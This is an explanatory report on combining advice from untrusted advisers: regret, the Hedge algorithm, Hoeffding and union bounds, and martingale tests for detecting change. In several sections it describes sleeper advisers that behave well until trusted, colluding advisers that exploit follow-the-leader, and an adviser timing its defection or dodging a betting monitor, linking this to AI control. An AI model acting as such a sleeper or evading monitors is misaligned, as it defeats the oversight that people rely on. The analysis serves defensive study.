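# Worst-case guarantees and high-probability bounds when advisers may be adversarial

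## The problem of combining advice from sources one cannot vouch for

Prediction with expert advice is a problem in statistics, game theory and computer science. Someone has to make a long series of predictions or decisions, with advice from several sources before each one, and nobody knows in advance which source to trust. Since the 1950s, researchers have studied how to turn the advice into decisions and what they can prove about the results.

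The technical literature calls the sources "experts", which is misleading because the theory does not assume they have any expertise. This report uses "adviser" for any source of predictions or recommendations, human or machine. The person or rule that combines the advisers' reports into one decision is the "aggregator", also called the "learner" or "forecaster" in some papers.

An aggregator's losses can be limited by a high-probability bound or a worst-case bound. A high-probability bound rests on an assumption about where the data come from, usually that they are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each round is a fresh draw from one unchanging distribution. Under that assumption, losses stay below a stated figure except with some small probability, delta. To interpret delta, one must know what is random, such as the draw of the data or the aggregator's own coin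 tosses. A worst-case bound needs no such assumption and holds for every sequence of advice and outcomes, including one chosen by an enemy. Foster and Vohra, in *Regret in the On-Line Decision Problem*, describe the problem behind it, in which the decision comes before any knowledge, "even probabilistic", of the state of the world. The choice between the two bounds matters more when an adviser has something to gain than when advisers are honest but fallible, because a scheming adviser's reports need not be draws from any fixed distribution.

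### The game, round by round

Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, explain the problem with rain. Every morning goes the same way:

1. Each adviser reports a number between 0 and 1, its stated probability of rain.
2. The aggregator hears all the reports and settles on a number of its own.
3. It rains (outcome 1) or stays dry (outcome 0).
4. Everyone takes a loss equal to the distance between their number and the outcome.

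An adviser who gives rain a probability of 0.8 loses 0.2 on a wet day and 0.8 on a dry one. These are the chances that the adviser would be wrong if it instead announced "rain" or "no rain" at random, choosing "rain" with probability 0.8. Other problems call for other losses, but a loss is always a number from 0 to 1 that measures how bad one round was, and total loss is the sum over all rounds.

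The table shows five invented days with three advisers. Each cell gives the adviser's report, with the loss in brackets. The aggregator picks B arbitrarily on day 1, then each day copies whichever adviser has the lowest total loss so far, a rule that many people would try first.

| Day | Weather | A | B | C | Aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | 0.9 (0.1) | 0.6 (0.4) | 0.2 (0.8) | copies B (0.4) |
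| 2 | dry | 0.9 (0.9) | 0.3 (0.3) | 0.2 (0.2) | copies A (0.9) |
| 3 | rain | 0.9 (0.1) | 0.4 (0.6) | 0.7 (0.3) | copies B (0.6) |
| 4 | dry | 0.8 (0.8) | 0.3 (0.3) | 0.4 (0.4) | copies A (0.8) |
| 5 | rain | 0.7 (0.3) | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.9 (0.1) | copies B (0.5) |
| Total loss | | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

Regret is the aggregator's total loss minus the total loss of the best single adviser in hindsight. The best here is C, so the regret is 3.2 − 1.8 = 1.4. The aggregator did worse than all three advisers because it never copied C and kept switching to A or B on days when the one it chose did badly. If it had averaged the three reports each morning, its total loss would have been about 2.03 and its regret about 0.23.

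The benchmark for regret is the single adviser who turns out best over the whole run. Someone who knew each morning which adviser would do best that day would have lost only 0.8 over the five days, but that is a hopeless target. The size of the regret means little by itself. Researchers want regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

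The aggregator in the table had full feedback: it could work out every adviser's loss each evening because it had heard all the reports and could see the outcome. If the advisers instead recommend treatments for a patient, the doctor sees how the patient fares on the treatment given but never learns what the others would have done. An aggregator that learns only the loss of the adviser it followed has bandit feedback, a name that comes from slot machines, where a gambler sees only what the chosen machine pays. The copying rule could not run with bandit feedback because it needs every adviser's total.

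An oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence of losses before the first round, while an adaptive adversary chooses each round's losses after seeing what the aggregator did in earlier rounds. In *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) consider an oblivious adversary realistic for weather, which forecasts do not affect, but unrealistic for the stock market or for a game in which the other players watch your moves. Either adversary may know the aggregator's rule, but if the rule is randomized, neither sees the current round's random draw before choosing that round's losses.

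In one sense, an adaptive adversary is not much more dangerous than an oblivious one. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that if a rule sets its probabilities from past outcomes alone, and not from its own earlier coin tosses, then a bound on its expected regret against every oblivious opponent also holds against adaptive ones. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice*, rely on the same equivalence and study only oblivious adversaries. The result is limited by how regret is defined. Ordinary regret scores adviser C on the rows the adversary actually wrote, but an adversary who reacts might have written quite different rows if the aggregator had followed C from the start. Policy regret, a stricter measure, accounts for this difference.

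### Why the yardstick is the best adviser

No rule can meet the stronger standard of low total loss on every sequence. Suppose the aggregator announces a number p for the chance of rain, and an opponent who knows the rule chooses the weather. If p is above one half, the opponent makes the day dry, and otherwise makes it rain. The aggregator then loses at least 0.5 every day, or at least n/2 over n days. Someone who ignores all advice and says 0.5 every day loses exactly n/2, so no rule for using advice has a lower worst-case total loss than ignoring it. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, with good reason, call this kind of analysis "fruitless".

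Subtracting the best adviser's loss from the aggregator's makes the problem interesting again. Most weather sequences look like coin tosses, so neither the aggregator nor any adviser does much better than guessing, and the difference between the aggregator's loss and the best adviser's stays small as long as there aren't too many advisers. The hard sequences are those with a pattern that one adviser predicts well. On these, the aggregator has to identify that adviser quickly and follow its advice.

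An aggregator that must give a plain yes or no by a fixed rule cannot achieve even this relative goal. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi take two advisers, one who always says rain and one who never does. An opponent who can run the rule in advance can make it wrong every day, for a total loss of n over n days. On any sequence, one of the two advisers is right at least half the time, so the regret is at least n/2 and the average regret per day never falls below 1/2. Lugosi, in *online learning with structured experts*, gives a version in which the aggregator must follow one of two advisers, and the environment assigns a loss of 1 to the one it follows and 0 to the other.

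An aggregator can avoid this problem by choosing at random which adviser to follow. It can publish the probabilities it uses without becoming easy to defeat, because the opponent has to fix the outcome before the aggregator makes its random choice. In the rain game, quoting a number between 0 and 1 has the same effect.

A relative standard has an obvious cost. When every adviser is hopeless, an aggregator with zero regret is hopeless as well.

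### Four kinds of adviser

Anyone deciding which assurance to rely on needs to ask why an adviser is wrong, even though the theory does not require it. It helps to distinguish four kinds of adviser.

An incompetent adviser is ignorant or noisy, but it isn't trying to mislead anyone. It tends to keep making the same kinds of errors, so its record is a fair guide to its future, and the i.i.d. assumption may do little harm. Adviser A in the table, who thinks rain likely every day, could be one.

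A self-interested adviser wants influence, such as a larger share of the aggregator's trust or next year's contract. It may privately put the chance of rain at 0.6 but report 0.9 if a bold forecast makes it more likely to top the rankings. It doesn't intend to harm the aggregator, but its reports now carry less information than its beliefs. An aggregator can therefore have low regret against the reports while doing much worse than it would have by following the best adviser's actual beliefs. The gap measured against those beliefs is called belief regret.

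The saboteur wants the aggregator to lose. It cares about its own total only insofar as a good record earns trust it can exploit later, and it will willingly accept a loss if the aggregator loses too.

The last type is the sleeper, which is reliable until it defects. It may have planned to defect before the first round, or someone may have bribed it in the hundredth. Until it defects, its record can be identical to an honest adviser's, so no amount of past data will tell the two apart. These categories overlap. A patient saboteur, for example, is also a sleeper.

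All four are special cases of a harsher game that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues analyse, in which a single adversary chooses both the advisers' reports and the weather. An adviser in this game is any function that takes the history so far, including the aggregator's own past predictions, and returns a new report. Flattery, exaggeration and delayed betrayal are all such functions, so a bound that holds for every function covers them regardless of the adviser's motive.

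### From a wartime weather station to the 1997 paper

James Hannan, who first solved a version of the problem, had been an army meteorologist in Montana, India and China during the Second World War. In *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010), he recalled telling a pilot that the low cloud would lift and blow away. The pilot trusted him, took off, and reported by radio at ten thousand feet that he was still in unbroken cloud. Hannan studied repeated games at Michigan State University in the mid-1950s and published the work in 1957. Game theorists already knew the copying rule in the table above as a form of "fictitious play", in which a player always chooses what would have done best against the past. To fix the rule's failings, Hannan smoothed it by adding random noise to each option's running total before picking the lowest. The resulting aggregator's average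 regret goes to zero against any opponent. David Blackwell reached a parallel result by a different method. *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (Blackwell, 1956) studies games that pay out a list of numbers instead of one. If the list holds the regret against each adviser, a player can steer all of the averages towards zero or below at once.

Thomas Cover solved the simplest case exactly in 1965. With two advisers, one always saying 1 and the other always 0, the smallest worst-case regret that any rule can achieve over n rounds is close to √(n/2π), or about 12.6 over a thousand rounds. As Gravin and colleagues describe it, the adversary that forces this regret picks one of the two advisers at random each round and makes that one right and the other wrong. Every rule then does equally well on average, and the regret arises only because one adviser finishes ahead by chance.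 Gravin and colleagues found the exact answer for three advisers in 2014, for games that end at a random time.

Hardly anyone outside Hannan's circle knew what his paper contained. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi attribute this partly to his cryptic writing and notation. They point out that Foster and Vohra's 1993 procedure for choosing among forecasters was a Hannan strategy that nobody had recognised as one. Computer scientists came to the problem afresh around 1990. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, and independently Volodya Vovk, devised rules that multiply an adviser's weight by a factor below one when it errs. Hedge, a rule of this kind, weights each adviser by an exponentially decreasing function of its past loss. Hannan's bound on regret grows in proportion to the number of advisers, whereas the bound for exponential weights grows with the square root of that number's logarithm, so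 the bound for a thousand advisers is less than twice the bound for ten.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (1997) built on Vovk's algorithm and, for binary outcomes, gave what they believed were the first precise bounds on the difference between the aggregator's loss and the best adviser's. They described their position as extreme, in that "no assumptions whatsoever can be made about the actual sequence" of outcomes. To their surprise, many of the standard statistical results they had found most useful had worst-case counterparts far stronger than they had expected. They suggested that the worst-case view might one day serve as an alternative foundation for the statistical theory of learning.

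## High-probability bounds from i.i.d. data, and how an adviser can void them

Suppose ten advisers have each answered the same questions over 1,000 past rounds. An adviser's record is its average loss over those rounds. Most people would hire the adviser with the best record, then worry that the record was luck. Statistical learning theory addresses this worry by treating the rounds as i.i.d. Each adviser then has a true error rate, which is the average loss it would have over endless further rounds, and we can calculate how far its record is likely to differ from that rate by chance.

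### From one adviser to ten

For a single adviser, the usual tool is an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Write n for the number of rounds, μ for the true error rate, and D for the amount by which the adviser's total loss exceeds nμ. The record overshoots the true rate by ε or more exactly when D is at least nε. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, bounds the chance of this in five steps:

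1. Pick a positive number λ. D is at least nε exactly when e^(λD) is at least e^(λnε).
2. A quantity that is never negative reaches a given level with probability at most its average divided by that level (Markov's inequality). So the chance is at most the average of e^(λD), divided by e^(λnε).
3. Because the rounds are independent, the average of e^(λD) equals the product of n averages, one per round.
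4. Each of those averages is at most e^(λ²/8), because a loss lies between 0 and 1 (Hoeffding's lemma).
5. The chance is therefore at most e^(nλ²/8 − λnε). The choice λ = 4ε makes this as small as possible and gives e^(−2nε²).

The same bound holds for a record that falls short of the true rate by ε or more, so the chance of an error that large in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives a margin of ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). With 1,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.043.

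That figure is too small for someone choosing among ten advisers. Seldin compares the problem to picking an archer for a competition after watching each candidate shoot once. Any one poor archer will probably miss, but if there are enough of them, one will probably hit the bullseye and get the place. The remedy is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. For N advisers, the chance that any record is off by ε or more is at most 2Ne^(−2nε²), and the margin becomes

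ε = √(ln(2N/δ)/2n).

For N = 10, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this is √(ln 400/2,000), or about 0.055. So with 95% confidence, every adviser's true error rate is within about 0.055 of its record. The adviser with the best record therefore has a true error rate at most 0.11 above that of the adviser with the lowest true rate, since both records may be off by about 0.055.

The margin hardly grows as advisers join or as δ shrinks, because both enter through a logarithm. The table gives it for 1,000 rounds.

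| Number of advisers | Margin at δ = 0.05 | Margin at δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.085 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.092 |
| 1,000 | 0.073 | 0.103 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.094 | 0.119 |

More precision is expensive. Ten advisers and a margin of 0.01 call for about 30,000 rounds.

A perfect record supports a much stronger conclusion. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this case separately because it only requires ruling out a bad adviser that happened to make no mistakes, rather than estimating every adviser's error rate. If answers are simply right or wrong, an adviser with a true error rate above ε makes no mistakes in n rounds with probability at most e^(−εn). For ten advisers and 1,000 rounds, the union bound gives ε = ln(200)/1,000, so with 95% confidence, every adviser with a perfect record is wrong less than 0.54% of the time.

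### What the 95 per cent refers to

The probability is over the draw of the 1,000 rounds. The true error rates are fixed but unknown, and only the records depend on chance. If we repeatedly drew 1,000 new rounds from the same distribution, all ten records would be within 0.055 of their true rates in at least 95% of the draws. Textbooks usually write the result as a limit on the true rate, which makes the true rate look random. Seldin writes it this way too but warns readers about it.

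So the 95% is not the chance that a particular adviser with a known record has a true rate within the margin. Calculating that requires knowing how common good and bad advisers were to begin with. The 95% is also not the share of future advice that will be right. And no one can tell from the 1,000 rounds alone whether they belong to the unlucky 5%. For example, a fair coin can come up heads a thousand times in a row, and someone who sees only those tosses will misjudge it.

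N has to count every adviser that anyone tried, including those who were dropped. Suppose a vendor has 1,024 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins. On average one of them gets all ten right, and the vendor presents that one to a client. A client who thinks there was only one candidate uses N = 1 and concludes that the adviser is wrong at most 30% of the time, when the real figure is 50%. With N = 1,024 the bound is 99%, which is correct but too loose to be useful. Seldin describes an innocent version, in which many research groups test methods on the same public dataset and publish the best results.

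### The argument against relying on it

Hidden failures inflate a record, but the vendor's coin-tosser does at least behave the same way before and after the client hires it. An adviser with aims of its own might not. The argument against trusting the bound in that case is short:

1. The bound limits future losses only if future rounds come from the same distribution as past ones.
2. An adviser's losses depend on its reports, and it chooses its reports.
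3. It can choose them differently once someone trusts it.
4. It can therefore make the condition in the first line false whenever it likes, and a smaller δ is no protection.

The bounds require new data to come from the same distribution as the data already seen. Seldin lists this as an assumption without which the results "are not valid", and gives the example of a language model that learns from *The Wall Street Journal* and is then applied to Twitter. The data must also be independent. An adviser could toss a fair coin once, before the first round, and then be always right or always wrong depending on the result. Its chance of being wrong in each round is one half, but its observed error rate is always 0 or 1, which differs from the true rate by 0.5 however long the trial lasts. The i.i.d. assumption can also fail without bad intent. If an operator uses past data to predict congestion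 on a network and reroutes traffic accordingly, the rerouting makes the predictions wrong.

The premise that an adviser chooses its reports is true of people and firms but not of thermometers. It's easy to overlook because the subject of the advice may itself be i.i.d. Seldin gives the weather as an example of an i.i.d. environment, since it is uncertain but doesn't play against anyone. But the forecaster might play against the person using the forecast, and the loss depends on both the forecast and the rain.

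To act differently once trusted, an adviser needs some cue that the trial is over, which could be a signed contract, a larger fee, or a sudden change in the questions people ask. If everyone knows that the trial lasts 1,000 rounds, the adviser can just count them. An aggregator can weaken this premise more than any other, by hiding when the trial ends or by never fully ending it. Hiding the end makes a betrayal harder to time well, but an adviser can still defect in a randomly chosen round.

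δ measures only the risk of an unrepresentative sample, assuming the distribution stays the same. Cutting δ from 5% to one in a million widens the margin for ten advisers from 0.055 to 0.092, but if an adviser switches from always right to always wrong, its error rate rises by 1. The theorem is still true, but it does not apply to this adviser because the distribution has changed.

### A sleeper with a perfect record

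A sleeper answers 1,000 questions correctly and every later question wrongly, while its only rival gets every tenth question wrong. After 1,000 rounds, the sleeper has made no errors and the rival has made 100. By the calculation for error-free records, the sleeper should make no more than about five errors in the next 1,000 rounds, but it makes 1,000, while the rival makes another 100.

The number of errors this causes depends on whether the aggregator keeps tracking the advisers' records. An aggregator that chooses once and stops checking makes all 1,000 errors. One that follows the leader, the copying rule from the rain example, copies 111 consecutive wrong answers from the sleeper before the sleeper's lead is gone, then switches to the rival. By round 2,000 it has made 200 or 201 errors, depending on how it breaks the tie, and the rival has made 200, so its regret is at most 1. Hedge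 also makes errors by trusting the sleeper before its weights shift, but unlike following the leader, it has a regret bound that covers every possible sequence.

### Following the leader into every trap

Following the leader keeps its regret low against the sleeper because the lead changes only once. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) proves that the rule's regret is at most the number of times one adviser overtakes another. With i.i.d. losses and one adviser better on average than the rest, that number stays finite. To make the regret grow, an opponent has to keep the lead changing, which is possible with just two advisers. In the table, the follower splits its trust evenly in round 1 because the totals are equal.

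| Round | Totals so far (A, B) | Follower copies | A's loss | B's loss | Follower's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | half each | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5, 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.5, 1 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5, 2 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The pattern then repeats. After 1,000 rounds A has lost 499.5, B has lost 500 and the follower has lost 999.25, so its regret is about 500. Someone who stuck with either adviser from the start would have lost about half as much as the follower.

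Two colluding advisers who know the right answers can produce this sequence on purpose. In each round, the adviser with fewer errors so far answers wrongly and the other answers correctly. Each is wrong about half the time in both the first 500 rounds and the next 500, so in this case the past averages do predict the future averages. The follower still loses nearly every round because each adviser is wrong exactly when the follower relies on it, and the advisers' individual error rates don't reveal this.

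The outcome depends on a very small detail. De Rooij and colleagues also ran a sequence in which A loses 1 in each of the first two rounds while B loses nothing, and the losses alternate from then on. B now leads from the end of round 1 onward, and the follower's regret over the whole run is 0.5.

Anyone who regularly picks the adviser with the best record so far is following the leader. Koolen, Grünwald and van Erven (2018), in *Combining Adversarial Guarantees and Stochastic Fast Rates in Online Learning*, point out that the standard statistical method, which picks whatever did best on the sample, becomes this rule when reapplied every round. They also show that the rule can fail even without an opponent if the pool of advisers is infinite. However long the trial, some mediocre advisers will have been lucky in every round so far, and the rule may pick one of them each time.

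### Checking whether the data look i.i.d.

One can test the i.i.d. assumption instead of trusting it. Modern tests do this by betting, as *Betting on Moments* (2026) describes. Each new loss gets a score between 0 and 1 based on its rank among all the losses so far, with ties broken at random. Suppose the losses are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, as it is for i.i.d. data. Then the scores are uniformly distributed, and a gambler who bets on where the next one will fall cannot expect to profit. A large profit is therefore evidence that the losses are not i.i.d. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) uses Ville's inequality to limit false alarms. If the losses are exchangeable and the gambler starts with 1 unit, the chance of ever reaching C units is at most 1/C. An alarm set at 100 units therefore has at most a 1% chance of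 ever going off falsely.

The sleeper passes this test as long as it keeps answering correctly. A run of 1,000 correct answers looks the same in any order, so random tie-breaking determines every score and the gambler has nothing to exploit.

After the defection, the test can raise the alarm quickly. Suppose the gambler splits the 1 unit into a fund for each round, putting 1/(m(m+1)) into the fund for round m. From round m on, the gambler bets that fund's whole balance every round that the score will be above 0.9. A winning bet pays ten times the stake. The fund for round 1,001 starts with about a millionth of a unit. Wrong answers are now the highest losses on record, so they all score above 0.99 at first, and each one multiplies the fund by ten. Together with the funds for the next few rounds, this fund sets off the alarm by the eighth wrong answer. After a million honest rounds instead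 of a thousand, the alarm would take fourteen wrong answers.

Eight errors are far better than a thousand, so this kind of monitoring is well worth having. But it can't prevent or reverse the losses in those eight rounds. The gambler also profits only from patterns it bets on. A bet that high and low scores will alternate would expose the colluding pair within about ten rounds, but a bet on a run of errors would miss them. An adviser who knows the betting scheme can look for a pattern it doesn't cover.

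### Dropping independence

A more technical reply is that statisticians no longer need the i.i.d. assumption. Hoeffding's argument uses independence only to split one average into a product of averages. One can instead take the rounds in order and use each round's expected loss given everything that happened before. Martingale inequalities, which are built this way, hold even if advisers learn, drift or react to one another.

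*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) uses confidence sequences to compare two forecasters with almost no assumptions about how the forecasts or outcomes arise. The margins of error hold at all times simultaneously, so an analyst can check the results daily and stop whenever they seem decisive. Choe and Ramdas applied the method to 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019 and found, with 95% confidence, that Las Vegas betting odds had outperformed the forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight on average over most of that period.

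Martingale methods estimate the average expected loss over the rounds played so far. The sleeper's expected loss was 0 in each of the first 1,000 rounds, so an estimate of 0 is exactly right, but it can't be used to predict the loss in round 1,001. In the i.i.d. setting, the distribution is assumed never to change, so an estimate from past rounds also applies to future ones. Martingale methods drop that assumption, so their estimates apply only to past rounds. They can show which adviser has been better so far, which may be enough to award a prize, but someone deciding whom to trust next still has to assume something about the future.

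### Batch and online guarantees

Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control*, a 2015 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, compares two ways of defining precisely what it means for a system to "predict well". Both measure the system against the best fixed predictor in some comparison class. Under a batch guarantee, a system trained on enough examples performs almost as well in expectation as the best predictor in the class on a new example from the same distribution. An online guarantee is a worst-case bound on regret, with the predictors in the class as the advisers.

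Christiano prefers the online guarantee. He considers the batch guarantee much weaker and "more or less impossible to use rigorously in a realistic scenario", since data that arrive after training normally come from a different distribution. He thinks the online guarantee is almost as easy to achieve. He admits that both are crude and that even an online guarantee describes an algorithm's performance poorly.

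Seldin attributes the difference to what happens after training. A batch learner analyses its data once and ships a result that never changes, so it has to assume that the world won't change either. An online learner keeps acting, observing and adjusting, so it can deal with spammers, who alter their messages to get past the filter, or with a chess opponent, whose moves are not independent draws.

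Christiano's objection to batch guarantees applies even without an adversary, because ordinary drift in the data can void them. A hostile adviser makes the objection stronger, since drift is often slow and coincides with the worst moment only by chance, while an adviser can choose that moment. The online guarantee has the drawback that it covers only a total over many rounds, while the batch guarantee, where it applies, covers the next case.

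### Where the i.i.d. premise is reasonable

"More or less impossible" is too strong for some uses, because the premise can be reasonable when an adviser follows a fixed method and the cases come from a stable source. For example, a published formula for estimating disease risk, applied to patients from the same population as before, does not change when doctors begin to trust it. In such settings the high-probability bound holds as stated, and an aggregator can often learn faster than worst-case methods allow.

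A fixed method is not enough. Everything it responds to, including the date, must also be the same in the trial and in real use. A program that gives correct answers until 1 January and wrong ones afterwards never changes, but it is still a sleeper.

The safest case is an audit in which the auditor supplies the randomness. Suppose an adviser hands over answers to 100,000 cases and can no longer alter them. The auditor then draws 1,000 cases at random and checks them carefully. The draws are not independent, because no case is drawn twice, but Seldin shows that Hoeffding's inequality still holds. With 95% confidence, the error rate across all 100,000 answers is within 0.043 of the rate in the sample. If the auditor checks ten advisers this way, then with 95% confidence all ten error rates are within 0.055 of their sample rates. These bounds hold even if an adviser is dishonest, because it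 committed to its answers before anyone knew which cases the auditor would draw.

The audit covers only the answers in the pile, so it gives no assurance about the adviser's next answer. It also measures the number of errors but not their severity. If the adviser deliberately gives wrong answers in the 50 of the 100,000 cases where errors do the most harm, a sample of 1,000 misses all 50 about 60% of the time.

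## Guarantees that hold for every sequence

An audit works on dishonest advisers because they can no longer change their answers. But most advice arrives one round at a time, and an adviser can choose each report after seeing everything that has happened so far. The aggregator can still limit its regret, whatever the advisers do, by controlling how much weight each adviser gets.

### The Hedge algorithm

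Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published Hedge in 1997. The user picks one positive number, the learning rate η, and the aggregator then repeats five steps every round:

1. Add up each adviser's losses so far. Call adviser i's total L_i.
2. Give adviser i the weight e^(−ηL_i).
3. Divide each weight by the sum of all the weights. The results are shares that add up to 1.
4. Average the advisers' reports using these shares, or pick one adviser at random with the shares as probabilities and follow it.
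5. When the outcome is known, record every adviser's loss.

In the five-day rain example, A, B and C lost 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 on the first day. With η = 1, their weights become 0.905, 0.670 and 0.449, or 45%, 33% and 22% of the total. An aggregator that averages the reports using weights computed this way loses about 2.17 over the five days, for a regret of 0.37. That is a smaller loss than the copying rule's but a larger one than the plain average's, so five days were too few for the weights to help.

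Hedge keeps every adviser's weight equal when the learning rate is zero. As the rate grows, nearly all the weight goes to the adviser with the lowest total loss so far, and Hedge approaches follow-the-leader.

### The proof

The proof tracks the sum of all the weights. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues used this method in 1997, and *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015) uses it as the standard method. N is the number of advisers, T is the number of rounds, and W_t is the sum of the weights just before round t. The aggregator's loss in a round is the average of the advisers' losses, weighted by their shares. If the aggregator picks an adviser at random, this is its expected loss.

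1. Before round 1 nobody has lost anything, so every weight is 1 and W_1 = N.
2. A loss of ℓ_i in round t multiplies adviser i's weight by e^(−ηℓ_i). So W_(t+1)/W_t equals the average of e^(−ηℓ_i) over the advisers, weighted by their shares.
3. All the losses lie between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's lemma, which also gave the high-probability margins, therefore limits this average to at most e^(−ηa + η²/8), where a is the aggregator's loss in round t.
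4. Multiplying over all T rounds gives W_(T+1) ≤ N·e^(−ηA + η²T/8), where A is the aggregator's total loss.
5. The sum of the weights is at least as large as any one of them. If the best adviser's total loss is B, then W_(T+1) ≥ e^(−ηB).
6. So e^(−ηB) ≤ N·e^(−ηA + η²T/8). Taking logarithms, dividing by η and rearranging gives

A − B ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The left side is the regret. The first term on the right is the price of finding the best adviser, and a higher learning rate reduces it. The second is the price of overreacting to each loss, which a higher learning rate increases. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at η = √(8 ln N/T), and the bound is then

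regret ≤ √((T ln N)/2).

For ten advisers and 1,000 rounds, the best learning rate is about 0.136 and the regret is at most 33.9, or 0.034 per round. With a thousand advisers, the bound rises only to 58.8. Multiplying the number of rounds by 100 multiplies the bound by ten, so the bound per round falls to a tenth.

Other texts give larger bounds for the same algorithm because they use a looser inequality in the third step. Seldin's main version has ηT/2 in place of ηT/8, which doubles the final bound. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) has ηT.

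The proof assumes nothing about the probability distribution of outcomes or the advisers' motives. Both kinds of bound use Hoeffding's lemma, but here the average is over the shares, which the aggregator sets, whereas in the i.i.d. argument it was over data that someone else supplied. The advisers enter the proof only through their losses, and the third step holds for any N numbers between 0 and 1, however they were chosen. Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth, in *Tight Worst-Case Loss Bounds for Predicting with Expert Advice*, remark that the advisers might be learning programs or people with private information. The guarantee also holds if the advisers are bribed or collude with each other.

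The best learning rate depends on T, which the aggregator may not know. The aggregator can restart Hedge after runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds, using the best rate for each run's length, which multiplies the bound by at most about 3.4. It can also lower the rate gradually, in proportion to 1/√t. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that this second method keeps the regret within a constant multiple of √(T ln N) no matter when the game stops. Even a saboteur who knows the learning rate and plans around it cannot push the regret above the bound.

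### The sleeper's damage

The sleeper from the last section answers correctly for 1,000 rounds and wrongly for the next 1,000, while the other adviser gets every tenth question wrong throughout. With two advisers and 2,000 rounds, the best learning rate is about 0.053 and the bound is 26.3. The table shows the losses of both advisers and the expected loss of an aggregator that uses Hedge.

| Rounds | Sleeper | Rival | Hedge |
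|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 0 | 100 | 13.3 |
| 1,001–1,111 | 111 | 11 | 98.2 |
| 1,112–2,000 | 889 | 89 | 102.4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 213.9 |

The regret is 13.9, about half the bound. Most of the harm occurs in the 111 rounds after the defection, when the aggregator loses nearly 0.9 per round. By round 1,111 the two advisers have equal totals, and from then on the aggregator does almost as well as the rival.

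After the defection, the aggregator loses 200.6 and the rival loses 100, so the sleeper has caused about 100 extra losses, which matches the lead it had built up by round 1,000. The two match because shares depend only on the difference between the totals. When the sleeper is k losses ahead, the aggregator gives it the same share whether the lead is growing or shrinking. As the lead shrinks, the aggregator therefore incurs the losses it avoided by following the sleeper while the lead grew, plus about 13 more before the sleeper's share becomes negligible.

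The bound limits this damage without any simulation. Over all 2,000 rounds, the aggregator can lose at most 26.3 more than the rival. In the first 1,000 rounds, the rival lost 100 and the aggregator lost at least 0, so in the second 1,000 the aggregator can lose at most 126.3 more than the rival, however the sleeper uses its lead.

A sleeper that waits longer can do more damage. After 10,000 perfect rounds against the same rival, it would have a lead of 1,000 and could inflict about 1,000 extra losses. But by then the aggregator would have saved almost that much by listening to it, and over 20,000 rounds its regret would still be at most 83.3. Hedge therefore prevents a sleeper from causing much more loss than it saved earlier.

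Hedge does slightly worse against this sleeper than following the leader, which made only 200 or 201 errors. But on the alternating losses, where following the leader lost 999.25 over 1,000 rounds, Hedge loses only about 509.

### Why the aggregator must randomise or average

An opponent can make any fixed yes-or-no rule wrong every day, as in the earlier example of two advisers who always disagree. With more advisers, the rule can do even worse relative to the best adviser. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) considers a rule that must follow one of K advisers and uses no randomness. Each round, the opponent gives a loss of 1 to the adviser the rule is about to follow and 0 to the others. After T rounds, the rule has lost T. The advisers' losses also total T, so the best adviser has lost at most T/K. With ten advisers and 1,000 rounds, the rule loses 1,000 and the best adviser loses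 at most 100.

Yes-or-no questions are easier for rules without randomness, because whenever a weighted majority vote is wrong, advisers holding at least half the weight were wrong, and they all lose weight together. Such a vote can keep its errors to a little over twice the best adviser's. This limit is useful when the best adviser is nearly perfect, but useless when it is right only half the time.

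Randomising removes the opponent's advantage. Suppose the two disagreeing advisers hold 52% and 48% of the weight. The opponent does the most harm by making the first adviser wrong, which gives the aggregator an expected loss of 0.52 instead of 1. That error also shifts weight to the second adviser, so the opponent has to switch targets next time. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe randomising as a way to "surprise" the adversary.

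Averaging works when a decision can lie between the advisers' recommendations and the loss from the averaged recommendation is no more than the average of the advisers' losses. Probabilities of rain meet both conditions. A surgeon choosing between two operations cannot perform half of each and would have to pick at random. With averaging, the bound applies to the actual loss, not just the expected loss.

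### How close Hedge comes to the best possible bound

No rule can do much better than Hedge in the worst case. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove this with fair coins. Each adviser tosses a coin every morning to decide whether to say "rain" or "dry", and another coin decides the weather. As in Cover's game with two advisers, every adviser and every rule has an expected loss of T/2, and the regret arises only because some advisers are luckier than others. When N and T are large, the luckiest adviser's total loss is, on average, below T/2 by close to √((T ln N)/2), which is Hedge's bound. Since the average regret is this large, at least one sequence must produce a regret at least as large.

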